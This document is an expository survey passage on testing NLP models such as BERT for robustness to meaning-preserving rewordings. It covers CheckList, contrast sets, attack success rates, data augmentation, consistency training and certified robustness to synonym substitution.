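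For a worst-case attack that returns one rewrite per text, let F be the share of texts whose predicted label it flips, and v the share of those successful rewrites that people judge valid. Then at least F × v of the texts have a valid rewrite that fools the model. The true share may be higher because the search stops at its first success, so it can miss a valid rewrite after finding an invalid one. TextFooler flipped BERT's predictions on 86.6% of single-sentence film reviews. The minimum is therefore about 80% using the 92% label agreement that Jin and colleagues measured, or about 32% using the 37% validity rate from Adversarial GLUE. These figures are rough because both validity rates come from somewhat different models and examples, but even 32% is a serious worst-case weakness.

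For an average-case test, let F be the share of all rewrites that flip the output and u the share of all rewrites that are invalid. At most u of the flips can come from invalid rewrites, so the flip rate among valid rewrites lies between

(F − u)/(1 − u) and F/(1 − u)

with 0 and 1 as the outer limits. In the visual-question experiment by Tang and colleagues, paraphrases changed 36.7% of the answers, and people rejected about 16% of a sample of paraphrases. The rate among valid paraphrases was then between 25% and 44%.

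An attack's validity rate has to be measured on its successful rewrites. For the imaginary perfect classifier, checking randomly chosen rewrites would give a validity rate of 99%, even though every successful rewrite was invalid.

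## Invariance tests in behavioural checklists, 2020

By 2020, researchers had tests for synonyms, paraphrases, word order and distracting sentences, but each had its own data and scoring. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a common format called CheckList, in which the tester examines a model's language abilities one at a time, as software engineers test the functions of a program. CheckList starts from people's ideas about what a model should be able to do, whereas the group's earlier rewrite rules came from a program that searched for a model's failures.

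### Abilities and test types

The tester fills in a table. Each row is an ability, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten to start with: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms and categories), robustness to typing errors and irrelevant additions, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, pronouns, who did what to whom, and logic. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with known correct outputs. For example, a sentiment model should not label "The food is not poor" negative.
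- An invariance test expects the same prediction after a meaning-preserving rewrite.
- A directional expectation test changes an input so that the output should move in a known direction. If the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline, the predicted sentiment should not become more positive.

Directional tests, like invariance tests, can run on unlabelled text because they compare a model's outputs with each other. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, require every rewrite xᵢ of an original x₀ to meet the expectation. For the "lame" example, with the margin of 0.1 that Ribeiro and colleagues allow, that means

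P(positive | xᵢ) ≤ P(positive | x₀) + 0.1

Invariance tests are a small part of the published test suites. Luz de Araujo and Roth count about 8,000 invariance cases out of 85,000 for sentiment, 3,000 out of 62,000 for duplicate questions and 2,000 out of 12,000 for reading comprehension.

### Building one invariance test

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a sentiment model reacts to place names. With *CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the software published alongside the paper, the test takes five steps:

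1. The tester collects unlabelled tweets addressed to airlines.
2. A function finds the place name in each tweet and makes copies with other places. Tweets that name no place drop out.
3. Each original and its copies form one test case.
4. The model labels every text.
5. A case fails if any copy gets a different label from the original and the probability has also moved by more than 0.1.

The tweets and probabilities in this example are invented. A tweet counts as negative if its probability of being positive is below 1/3, positive if it is above 2/3, and neutral if it is in between, the same rule Ribeiro and colleagues used for BERT and RoBERTa.

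| Tweet | Original place | Denver | Canada | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great crew on the flight to Boston | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 | Pass |
| Stuck in Dallas again | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.12 | Pass, still negative |
| Do you fly to Cuba? | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.60 | Pass, new label but a move of only 0.05 |
| I miss the lounge in San Jose | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.25 | Fail, neutral to negative |

The failure rate is 25% of cases, although only one rewrite in eight caused a failure. The gap between the two rates grows with the number of rewrites per case, just as an attack's success rate grows with the number of attempts, so a failure rate is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how many rewrites each case had.

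In the second step, the tester counts only tweets with a place name that can be changed. This avoids a problem with the 2018 rewrite rules, whose flip rates depended on how many inputs a rule applied to.

For tests written from scratch, the software fills in templates. The template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." gives 300 sentences from five negations, six verbs and ten things. RoBERTa can suggest words that fit a slot in a sentence, but they may change its meaning. Its top five replacements for "good" in "This is a good movie" are "great", "horror", "bad", "terrible" and "cult". The tester therefore has to sort the suggestions by hand or keep only those that WordNet lists as synonyms.

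### Five sentiment models

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on film reviews. The table gives failure rates in percent.

| Change or input | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap place names | Invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
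| Swap people's names | Invariance | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Replace neutral words | Invariance | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Add a random web address or user name | Invariance | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Invariance | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Minimum functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

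Ribeiro and colleagues were surprised that the two research models beat the commercial ones on almost every test that did not depend on recognising neutral text. They did not keep that lead on the invariance tests, where Microsoft's model did better than BERT on four of the five. With 500 cases per test, the size of the released samples, a failure rate of 7% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so the place-name results for Microsoft, BERT and RoBERTa are effectively tied. Google's failure rate of 20.8% is clearly worse.

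*Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) had argued before the name test that a sentiment system should treat "I hate Katy Perry" and "I hate Taylor Swift" alike. The problem persisted in later models. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) swapped names associated with different countries in real tweets and found that names from certain countries changed the predictions of widely used hate speech classifiers by up to 23%.

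### Duplicate questions and reading comprehension

Many of CheckList's best-known failures are not invariance failures. On the Quora task, the highest rates come from minimum functionality tests.

| Change or input | Type | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms in real pairs | Invariance | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Invariance | 18.2% | 12.0% |
| Change the same name in both questions | Invariance | 11.8% | 9.4% |
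| Exchange the two questions | Invariance | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase one question, expect "duplicate" | Directional | 69.0% | 25.0% |
| "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | Minimum functionality | 65.8% | 98.6% |
| "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" | Minimum functionality | 97.4% | 100.0% |

The active and passive questions about Anna and Benjamin mean the same thing, so this test involves a meaning-preserving rewrite. But the model receives both questions in one input, and the tester checks its answer against the known label, "duplicate".

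RoBERTa failed nearly all the tests in both of the last two rows. A model that always answered "duplicate" would fail none in the first of these rows and all in the second, and a model that guessed would fail half in each. RoBERTa's failures would result if it called two questions duplicates whenever the names came in the same order, and non-duplicates whenever the order was reversed. It also failed every pair like "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?", which fits the same rule.

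Luz de Araujo and Roth found that the released test suite mistakenly labels pairs like "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" as duplicates. RoBERTa is reported to have failed every such pair, which would normally mean that it called the questions duplicates despite the reversed names. But if Ribeiro and colleagues scored it against the mistaken labels, it correctly classified every pair as non-duplicates.

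"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" also reports tests of a large BERT model for reading comprehension, which had an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD. Two of the listed tests are invariance tests. A typing error in the question changed 11.6% of the answers, and an irrelevant sentence added to the passage changed 9.8%. The other tests are minimum functionality tests, with failure rates from 20% to 100%. The model failed every time on passages like "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." with the question "Who is not an actor?"

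One pair of these tests indirectly shows an invariance failure. Given a passage like "John is not a doctor, Mary is", the model wrongly named the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped the men's and women's names, the model wrongly named the woman 3.2% of the time.

### The two user studies

Ribeiro and colleagues first ran a session of about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service. The team already had benchmarks for problems such as negation and added new examples whenever it fixed a bug. In the session it came up with about 30 tests, half of them minimum functionality tests and the rest split roughly equally between the other two types. With the researchers' help, it implemented about 20 of them in the time available. The team found many bugs it had not known about and said it would adopt the method. This is encouraging, since the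 service had already been through many rounds of fixes, but there was no comparison group, and five hours of any structured testing might have found new bugs.

In the second study, eighteen people with NLP experience, eight from industry and ten from universities, spent two hours testing BERT on Quora questions. A comparison group of six received no guidance, another six received the list of abilities, and the remaining six received both the list and the template tools.

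| Average per participant | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list. The templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40 but added less than one bug per person. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but a new user who rated the same bugs gave almost identical totals.

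Because time was short, all 18 participants wrote only minimum functionality tests. The study therefore supports listing abilities but provides no evidence about how well people write invariance tests.

### From attack to regression test

CheckList's software saves a suite of tests, so a team that trains a new version of a model can test it on the same inputs as the old one. Engineers call this regression testing because it catches things that used to work and no longer do. An adversarial attack searches for new inputs each time it runs, so its success rates on two versions of a model come from different texts. CheckList doesn't replace attacks, however, and Ribeiro and colleagues place worst-case security outside its scope.

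Behavioural checklists also changed what testers report. Instead of one accuracy figure, a team gets a list such as "place names: 7.0%, typing errors: 5.6%", and each line identifies something the team can try to fix. According to *AutoTestForge* (2025), later researchers built similar suites for hate speech detectors and clinical models. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's rewrites to prompted language models.

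Comparing failure rates between versions can still miss a change. In *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021) trained copies of ALBERT, a variant of BERT, that differed only in the random elements of training. Apart from one outlier that performed poorly, the copies had similar failure rates on most of the 18 CheckList tests, but on most tests they failed on different cases. Gains and losses can cancel out in a failure rate, as in accuracy, so a regression test should also compare results case by case.

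A suite also can't catch faults in behaviour it doesn't cover. *AdaT²* (2026) planted eight faults in an airline's conversational agent. One suite detected all eight. Another detected only five, mainly because few of its tests touched the behaviour that the other three faults affected. The better suite found only four of eight faults in a retail agent.

### Contrast sets

Invariance tests can't detect overstability. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, tested for it by making small changes that usually reverse the correct label. In one example, they changed a debate question from whether schools should require uniforms to be "worn" to whether they should be "banned", so an argument against uniforms went from opposing the proposal to supporting it.

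They define a contrast set around an input x as a sample from

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where y′ is the correct label of x′ and d measures how far apart two inputs are. In practice, no formula computes d. Experts who know the dataset, usually the people who built it, judge what counts as a small change. They write the changes without looking for a model's failures, so that the test doesn't favour or penalise a particular model. Most examples took one to three minutes each. A model is consistent on a set if it gets the original and every changed version right.

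Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, and every model they tested scored lower on them. For four datasets, they also tested themselves on examples that other members had written.

| Dataset | Model, original | Model, contrast | Model consistent | People, original | People, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
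| Quoref (reading comprehension) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (reading comprehension) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

On Quoref, people's scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so part of the model's drop may come from harder questions. On film reviews, people's scores barely fell.

Each film-review set has one original and one changed review. The model got both right in 77.8% of sets and the changed review right in 84.2%, so it got only the changed review right in 6.4%. If its accuracy on these originals matched its usual 93.8%, it got only the original right in another 16.0%. When the two correct labels are opposite, getting exactly one right means giving both reviews the same label. The model would therefore have been overstable on about 22% of the sets, and would almost never have got both reviews wrong.

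Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can reveal errors but can't show that there are none, because nobody can label every input near the original.

### Translation without a reference

A sentence usually has more than one correct translation, so a tester can't require identical translations of two paraphrases. He, Meister and Su (2019), in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, used a looser metamorphic relation. They replaced one noun or adjective in a sentence with another that BERT predicted as plausible in the same position. This usually changes the meaning, but the translation should keep its grammatical structure. Google translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese correctly. When "tall" replaced "smart", the Chinese sentence meant "I live on campus, I am tall."

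To compare structures, a parser lists the grammatical relations in each translation, such as subject and object. If n_r(A) is the number of times relation r occurs in translation A, the distance between translations A and B is

D(A, B) = Σ_r |n_r(A) − n_r(B)|

The program reports a sentence when the distance exceeds a threshold. From 200 sentences in CNN articles, it produced about 92 reports for Google Translate and 100 for Bing. He and colleagues checked only the original and the most distant variant in each report, and confirmed a translation error in 64 of the Google reports and 70 of the Bing reports. Comparing the translations as plain character strings was less precise, with real errors in 55 of 100 Google reports.

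About three in ten reports were false alarms, which is acceptable to a developer when the alternative is paying for reference translations. It is harder to establish how many errors the method misses. If a system drops the same phrase from every variant, the structures match and the test passes despite the error.

*Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020) checks whether a noun phrase has similar translations in different surrounding text, which is closer to an ordinary invariance test. PatInv instead tests for overstability. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) describes it as relying on the assumption that sentences with different meanings should not have the same translation.

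### Toolkits

Most attacks had separate code, which made them hard to compare. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) rebuilt 16 of them from four interchangeable parts: a goal, such as flipping the label; a transformation, such as replacing a word with a neighbour; constraints on which rewrites to allow; and a search method. A tester can tighten the constraints while keeping the same search method. This kind of comparison showed how much TextFooler's success depended on loose constraints.

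In *Robustness Gym*, Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021) combined four kinds of evaluation in one program: subgroups of a dataset, rewrites, attacks and ready-made test sets. In a three-hour trial with the sentiment team at the software company Salesforce, they tested the team's model on 172 groups of examples and found that performance fell on 12 of them, by up to 18%. Goel and colleagues also complained that CheckList and TextAttack help people write tests but give little guidance on which to run next.

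Few developers reported evaluation results, even as testing tools improved. In September 2020, Goel and colleagues checked all 3,301 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found evaluation information for only 197, or 6%.

### What a failure rate leaves out

CheckList's failure rates don't reflect how often users write the inputs being tested. The share of all inputs affected by a fault is the model's failure rate on that type of input multiplied by the share of inputs of that type. Microsoft's model failed every case like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", but only 5.6% of the typing-error cases. If one tweet in a thousand had the first form and a fifth contained such typing errors, the first fault would affect 0.1% of tweets and the second 1.1%, so the fault with the lower failure rate would affect more tweets. These frequencies are invented,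 and CheckList doesn't provide real ones. BERT did badly on several negation templates, yet was right on 91.5% of the film-review sentences that contained a negation.

The failure rate also depends on which test cases the author chooses. Ribeiro and colleagues tested synonyms on the Quora task in two ways. On simple template questions, such as how to become more "vocal" or more "outspoken", BERT failed 22.8% and RoBERTa 39.2%. On real question pairs with a synonym swapped in, BERT failed 13.1% and RoBERTa 12.7%. The two tests measure slightly different things, but a reader who saw only the first would conclude that RoBERTa handled synonyms much worse than BERT.

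Ribeiro and colleagues don't report how many of the rewrites were valid, which matters more when failure rates are low. If 10% of the synonym cases contained a bad synonym, BERT's failure rate on the rest could be from about 3% to 15%.

Another difficulty is that 500 sentences from one template all test a single construction. A 100% failure rate on them is good evidence about that construction but weak evidence about the ability in general. For example, RoBERTa's apparent rule about the order of names fits short questions about two people but may not hold elsewhere, since other models trained on the Quora data mostly accepted PAWS pairs with swapped words as paraphrases. Templates also suit English better than many other languages. *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (2023) notes that CheckList can choose between "a lawyer" and "an engineer"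 but can't make several words in a sentence agree, as languages with richer word endings require.

*Multilingual CheckList* (2022) argues that testers can only judge a test suite by comparing it with others, and that the comparison depends on what they value. One suite may find more bugs while another covers more varied inputs.

A model can pass a suite without being useful. Luz de Araujo and Roth took a BERT model trained on SQuAD and trained it further on CheckList cases alone. Its average pass rate on new cases from the same tests, calculated from their combined scores, rose from about 56% to about 90%, but its share of exactly correct answers on ordinary SQuAD questions fell from 84.58% to 3.82%. When they mixed ordinary questions into the training data, it scored 85.45% on SQuAD and passed about 98% of the tests.

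## Training models to ignore changes of wording, 2018 to 2022

The most direct way to stop a model from changing its prediction when an example is reworded is data augmentation, or retraining the model with reworded examples that keep their original labels. Several groups that built tests between 2018 and 2020 tried this on their own tests. Other researchers changed the training objective to penalize differences between the model's outputs for the original and reworded examples, and some built models whose output provably stays the same under a fixed list of substitutions.

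### Data augmentation

The table compares models before and after augmentation, on rewrites and on ordinary test data.

| Added to the training data | Measure on rewrites | Before | After | Score on ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN paraphrases, film reviews | Examples broken | 41.8% | 31.4% | 83.1% → 83.0% |
| SCPN paraphrases, entailment | Examples broken | 33.8% | 19.8% | 82.1% → 82.7% |
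| SEAR rewrites, visual questions | Errors | 12.6% | 1.4% | 55.6% → 54.3% |
| SEAR rewrites, sentiment | Errors | 12.6% | 3.4% | 77.9% → 78.7% |
| Generated paraphrases, BERT on SQuAD | F1 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 91.0 → 90.9 |
| Paraphrases with borrowed words, BERT on SQuAD | F1 | 63.2 | 73.9 | 91.0 → 90.5 |
| PAWS pairs, BERT on Quora questions | Accuracy | 33.5% | 85.0% | 90.5% → 90.5% |

Ordinary performance hardly fell, but in every row the training rewrites came from much the same source as the test rewrites. Iyyer and colleagues used the same templates for both, Ribeiro and colleagues the same rules, and Zhang and colleagues the same word-swapping program. Gan and Ng's borrowed-word test, whose questions were written by people, is a partial exception. The table is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to handle the kind of rewrite it was trained on, but weak evidence that it becomes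 less sensitive to wording in general.

Training reduced failures most when the rewrites were most alike. Training on SEAR rewrites removed 89% of the errors on visual questions and 73% on sentiment, and training on PAWS removed 77%. Training on SCPN's more varied paraphrases reduced the share of broken examples by only 25% and 41%. Part of the difference is due to SCPN's stricter measure, which counts an example as broken after a single failure.

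Unlike the other training sets, PAWS mostly trains a model to notice a change rather than ignore it, because most of its Quora pairs are not paraphrases. Training on 6,000 of these pairs raised the area under the precision-recall curve for BERT and DIIN from about 30% to 74%, and it was still rising when the pairs ran out. Swapped sentences from Wikipedia also helped on Quora questions. Adding 30,397 of them to the PAWS-Wiki training data raised DIIN's score on PAWS-QQP from 58.5% to 70.6%, compared with 77.8% after training on Quora swaps.

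A fairer check is to try a method on tests that other people built. *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (2022) reports F1 gains over BERT of 4.1 and 3.7 points on two versions of Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, 1.0 on Gan and Ng's generated paraphrases, and 4.2 on their borrowed-word questions. Gan and Ng gained more on the borrowed-word questions, 10.7 points, by training on paraphrases designed for that test.

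### A penalty for disagreement

In data augmentation, an input and its rewrite are two separate examples that happen to share a label. A consistency loss links them by penalising the model when its outputs for the two differ:

L = cross-entropy(f(x), y) + λ · KL(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′))

Here p(·|x) stands for the probabilities that the model gives to the possible labels of x. The first term is the ordinary training loss, which is −ln of the probability given to the correct label y. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

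KL = Σ_c p(c|x) · ln[p(c|x) / p(c|x′)]

It is zero when the two sets are identical. The number λ sets how much weight the penalty gets.

Suppose a film review is positive, there are only two labels, and λ is 1. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 for the original and 0.6 for the rewrite, the penalty is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.09.

| P(positive), original | P(positive), rewrite | Cross-entropy | KL | Total loss |
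|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |

The second row would pass an invariance test because the label is still "positive", but the loss already penalises the shift in probability. In the last two rows the penalty is zero even though the model is undecided or wrong. Only the cross-entropy term pushes the model towards the right answer, so a model trained on the penalty alone could give every review the same output.

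### Consistency on unlabelled text

The penalty doesn't involve the correct label y, so it also works on unlabelled text. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) used this to train classifiers with very few labels. Their method, UDA, computes the ordinary loss on a handful of labelled texts and the consistency loss on a much larger unlabelled set. For most tasks, they made the rewrites by back-translation through French. They sampled translations at random instead of taking the most probable one because they found that varied paraphrases helped more.

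Their penalty differs slightly in form from the formula above. It is the cross-entropy between the output of a frozen copy of the model for the original and the model's output for the rewrite. Cross-entropy equals KL plus a quantity that depends only on the first set of probabilities, which here is the output for the original. Freezing the copy keeps that quantity constant, so minimising the cross-entropy is the same as minimising KL. It also means that each training step moves the output for the rewrite towards the output for the original, and never the reverse.

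The table shows error rates on full-length film reviews with only 20 labelled examples.

| Starting point | Labelled reviews only | With UDA |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 43.27% | 25.23% |
| BERT, smaller version | 18.40% | 5.45% |
| BERT, larger version | 11.72% | 4.78% |
| Larger BERT with further pretraining on film reviews | 6.50% | 4.20% |

The larger BERT had an error rate of 4.51% when trained on all 25,000 labelled reviews, so UDA matched that result with 20 labelled reviews. The gain was much smaller on five-level Yelp ratings. With 2,500 labels, the best version of UDA had an error rate of 32.08%, compared with 32.39% without UDA. BERT trained on all 650,000 labels had an error rate of 29.32%.

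Xie and colleagues explain the method by treating each text as a point and drawing a line between any two texts that a rewrite can connect. If rewrites never change the correct label, one labelled text is enough to settle the label of every text connected to it, however long the chain. Let Pᵢ be the probability that a text belongs to connected group i. The probability that m labelled examples leave a new text's label undetermined is then

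Σᵢ Pᵢ (1 − Pᵢ)^m

With 20 labels placed at random, the chance that a given group gets none is about one in a million if there are two equal groups and 82% if there are 100. Better rewrites connect more texts, so there are fewer groups and fewer labels are needed.

The argument depends on every rewrite being valid. A single bad rewrite that connects a favourable review to an unfavourable one merges their two groups, and labels can then spread to reviews they don't fit. Real training is less sensitive to bad rewrites, because a few bad pairs have little influence among many good ones.

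UDA was designed to reduce the need for labeled data. Xie and colleagues report error rates but not how often rewording an input changes the model's prediction. Their results show that consistency training can make a model more accurate, but a user who wants one less sensitive to wording would have to measure that separately.

### Answer, ask, answer again

Shah and colleagues aimed directly at steadier answers when they released their human rephrasings of visual questions in 2019. They didn't train on those rephrasings. Instead, they attached a question generator to an existing visual question-answering model and trained the two together in a cycle:

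1. The answering model receives a picture and a question Q, and gives probabilities A′ for the possible answers.
2. The generator receives A′ and the parts of the picture that the answering model relied on, and writes a new question Q′.
3. The answering model answers Q′, which gives A″.

Access to the relevant parts of the picture matters because an answer such as "yes" fits a huge number of questions. With A as the correct answer, the total loss is

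L = L_answer(A, A′) + 1.0 · L_question(Q, Q′) + 0.5 · L_cycle(A, A″)

The last term compares the second answer with the correct answer, not with the first. The method is therefore closer to data augmentation than to the KL penalty, and Shah and colleagues describe it as augmentation that happens during training.

Two precautions keep the cycle from doing harm. A filter discards a generated question unless the answering model gets it right or its representation has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the original question's. The cycle loss also stays off for the first 5,500 training steps, because the two untrained networks could otherwise learn to satisfy it with useless questions and answers that happen to fit each other.

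| | BUTD | Pythia | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy, original model | 65.05% | 65.78% | 66.04% |
| With question generator | 65.38% | 65.39% | 66.27% |
| With cycle loss, no filter | 60.84% | 62.08% | 64.96% |
| With cycle loss and filter | 65.53% | 66.03% | 66.77% |
| Accuracy on rephrasings, original model | 51.22% | 54.20% | 55.87% |
| Accuracy on rephrasings, full method | 52.58% | 55.65% | 56.59% |
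| CS(4), original model | 34.47% | 39.49% | 39.87% |
| CS(4), full method | 42.55% | 44.30% | 48.18% |

Without the filter, all three models became less accurate on ordinary questions than they had been before any special training. Bad rewrites distort the results of a test, but in training they made the models themselves worse. However, the filter can discard some of the questions that would help most, because a valid but unusual rephrasing that the model gets wrong may fail both conditions.

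BAN's CS(4), the share of question groups in which it got all four wordings right, rose by 8.3 points, while its accuracy on the rephrasings rose by 0.7 points. Most of the improvement came from getting the same questions right in every wording, which was the method's purpose. The exact size of the CS(4) gain is uncertain because BAN's original consensus scores are slightly inconsistent with each other. If the error is in the original CS(4), the true starting value was at least 41.8% and the gain was at most 6.4 points.

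This is better evidence than most of the augmentation results, because people wrote the test questions and a network wrote the training questions. A model can't have improved just by learning patterns in the network's wording.

### Pulling paraphrases together

ConClaT, the method in *Contrast and Classify*, applies its extra loss to the model's internal representation of a picture and question instead of to its answers. It uses a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for placing related examples close together and unrelated ones far apart. For an example i and a related example p, the loss is

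−ln[exp(s_ip / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ)]

where s is the cosine between two representations, the sum runs over the other examples in the batch, and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss is small only if p is much closer to i than the rest are. Questions with the same answer count as related, and paraphrases of the same question get extra weight.

The unrelated examples include questions about the same picture and similar questions, both with different answers. These difficult examples discourage the model from treating everything that looks alike as equivalent. CS(4) was 53.99% when the batches included them and 53.42% when the unrelated examples were drawn only at random.

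The paraphrases came from back-translation with 88 pairs of translation models, and a strict similarity filter left three per question. Training alternated between the contrastive loss and the ordinary loss.

| Training of the same model | CS(4) | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No paraphrases | 51.82% | 66.46% |
| Paraphrases, ordinary loss | 52.36% | 66.31% |
| Paraphrases, ConClaT | 53.99% | 66.98% |

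Adding the paraphrases alone raised CS(4) by half a point. ConClaT used the same data but also linked each question to its paraphrases, which added another 1.6 points. Questions from Shah and colleagues' generator were less useful. Adding them with the ordinary loss left CS(4) at 51.85% and lowered ordinary accuracy to 64.50%.

But the choice of model mattered more than either remedy. Without special training, the model in the table's first row scored 3.6 points higher on CS(4) than BAN did after cycle training.

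### Guarantees for every combination of synonyms

All these methods train on a sample of rewrites, but there are far too many possible rewrites for any sample to cover. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed every word in a film review to be replaced by any word close to it in meaning, which gave the median review 10³¹ possible versions. They trained classifiers so that a program can prove, for a given review, that none of those versions changes the predicted label.

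The proof uses interval bounds. A model represents each word by a list of numbers. For each position in the list, the program finds the lowest and highest value among the word and its allowed substitutes. It then uses these ranges to bound the output of each later step of the model, ending with the final score. If even the worst score in the final range gives the correct label, the program certifies the review.

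For example, suppose a classifier represents each word as two numbers, v₁ and v₂, and calls a one-word review positive when v₁ + v₂ − 3 is above zero. "Good" is (3, 1) and "fine" is (1, 3), so both score 1 and swapping them doesn't change the label. But the program keeps only each number's range, 1 to 3, and the lowest score those ranges allow is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. It therefore can't certify the review, even though neither word has the values (1, 1). If the two words were (3, 2) and (2, 3), the lowest possible score would be 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the program would certify the review.

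A certificate therefore proves that the model is steady on an input, while a missing certificate proves nothing. Training narrows the gap. Jia and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the worst-case loss:

(1 − κ) · loss + κ · upper bound

They began with narrow ranges and gradually widened them, and let the model adjust its word representations so that the ranges fitted more tightly. Without that adjustment, they could certify at most 52.2% of the reviews.

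| Training of a film-review classifier | Correct under genetic attack | Certified correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Four random rewrites added per review | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two columns, because an attack can miss a harmful rewrite and the bounds can be too cautious. For the certified model, the columns differ by less than a percentage point. Augmentation did much better on entailment, where only the short hypothesis could change, so there were fewer combinations to cover. A word-count model trained on random rewrites got 68.5% right under attack, compared with 75.0% after training with interval bounds.

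Training for the guarantee lowered accuracy on unaltered film reviews from 89% to 81%, and on entailment from 83% to 79%. It also took two to four times as long. However, the program certified 1,000 reviews in five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

The certificate covers only the listed substitutions. Jia and colleagues based their lists on Alzantot and colleagues' attack. They fixed each list in advance and allowed each word to change only once. But if a list includes a substitution that reverses the meaning, such as "just" for "hardly", a certified model is guaranteed to keep its label anyway, which is overstability.

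Jia and colleagues also considered a simpler way to guarantee robustness, by giving all neighbouring words the same representation. When they followed the chains of neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary fell into one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier built on that group would make the same prediction whichever of these words a sentence used, so it would be nearly useless for sentiment.

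*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same kind of bounds to changed characters as well as synonyms. Neither approach extended easily to BERT. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers and become too wide to certify anything.

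SAFER, a method from 2020, avoids this problem by training on texts in which it randomly replaces words with synonyms, so it works with any kind of model. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports one comparison in which SAFER gained some robustness only when its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82%. The paper's own method certified 90.58% of Yelp reviews and 76.45% of film reviews, about seven points more than the next best method on each.

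### When a model learns to ignore too much

Training for invariance penalizes a model when its output changes after a rewording. The model can lower this penalty by learning which words mean the same thing, or by becoming less sensitive to individual words in general. The second makes it overstable, meaning its output can stay the same even when a change of wording changes the meaning.

An example from the study by Chen and colleagues shows why the two faults are hard to separate. BERT correctly judged two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems to be duplicates. It changed its answer when "digital" became "digitized" in one of them, but still answered "duplicate", with a probability of 97.6%, when "difference" became "sameness" instead. BERT therefore showed both faults on the same pair. Training it to react less to changes of wording could fix the first error,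 but would also have to avoid making the second worse.

Chen and colleagues explain the danger in terms of distance in the model's representation. A rewrite that replaces many words with synonyms can lie further from the original than a rewrite with one antonym, although only the antonym changes the correct label. A model trained to keep its output constant out to the distance of the synonym rewrite may therefore give the same output for the antonym rewrite too.

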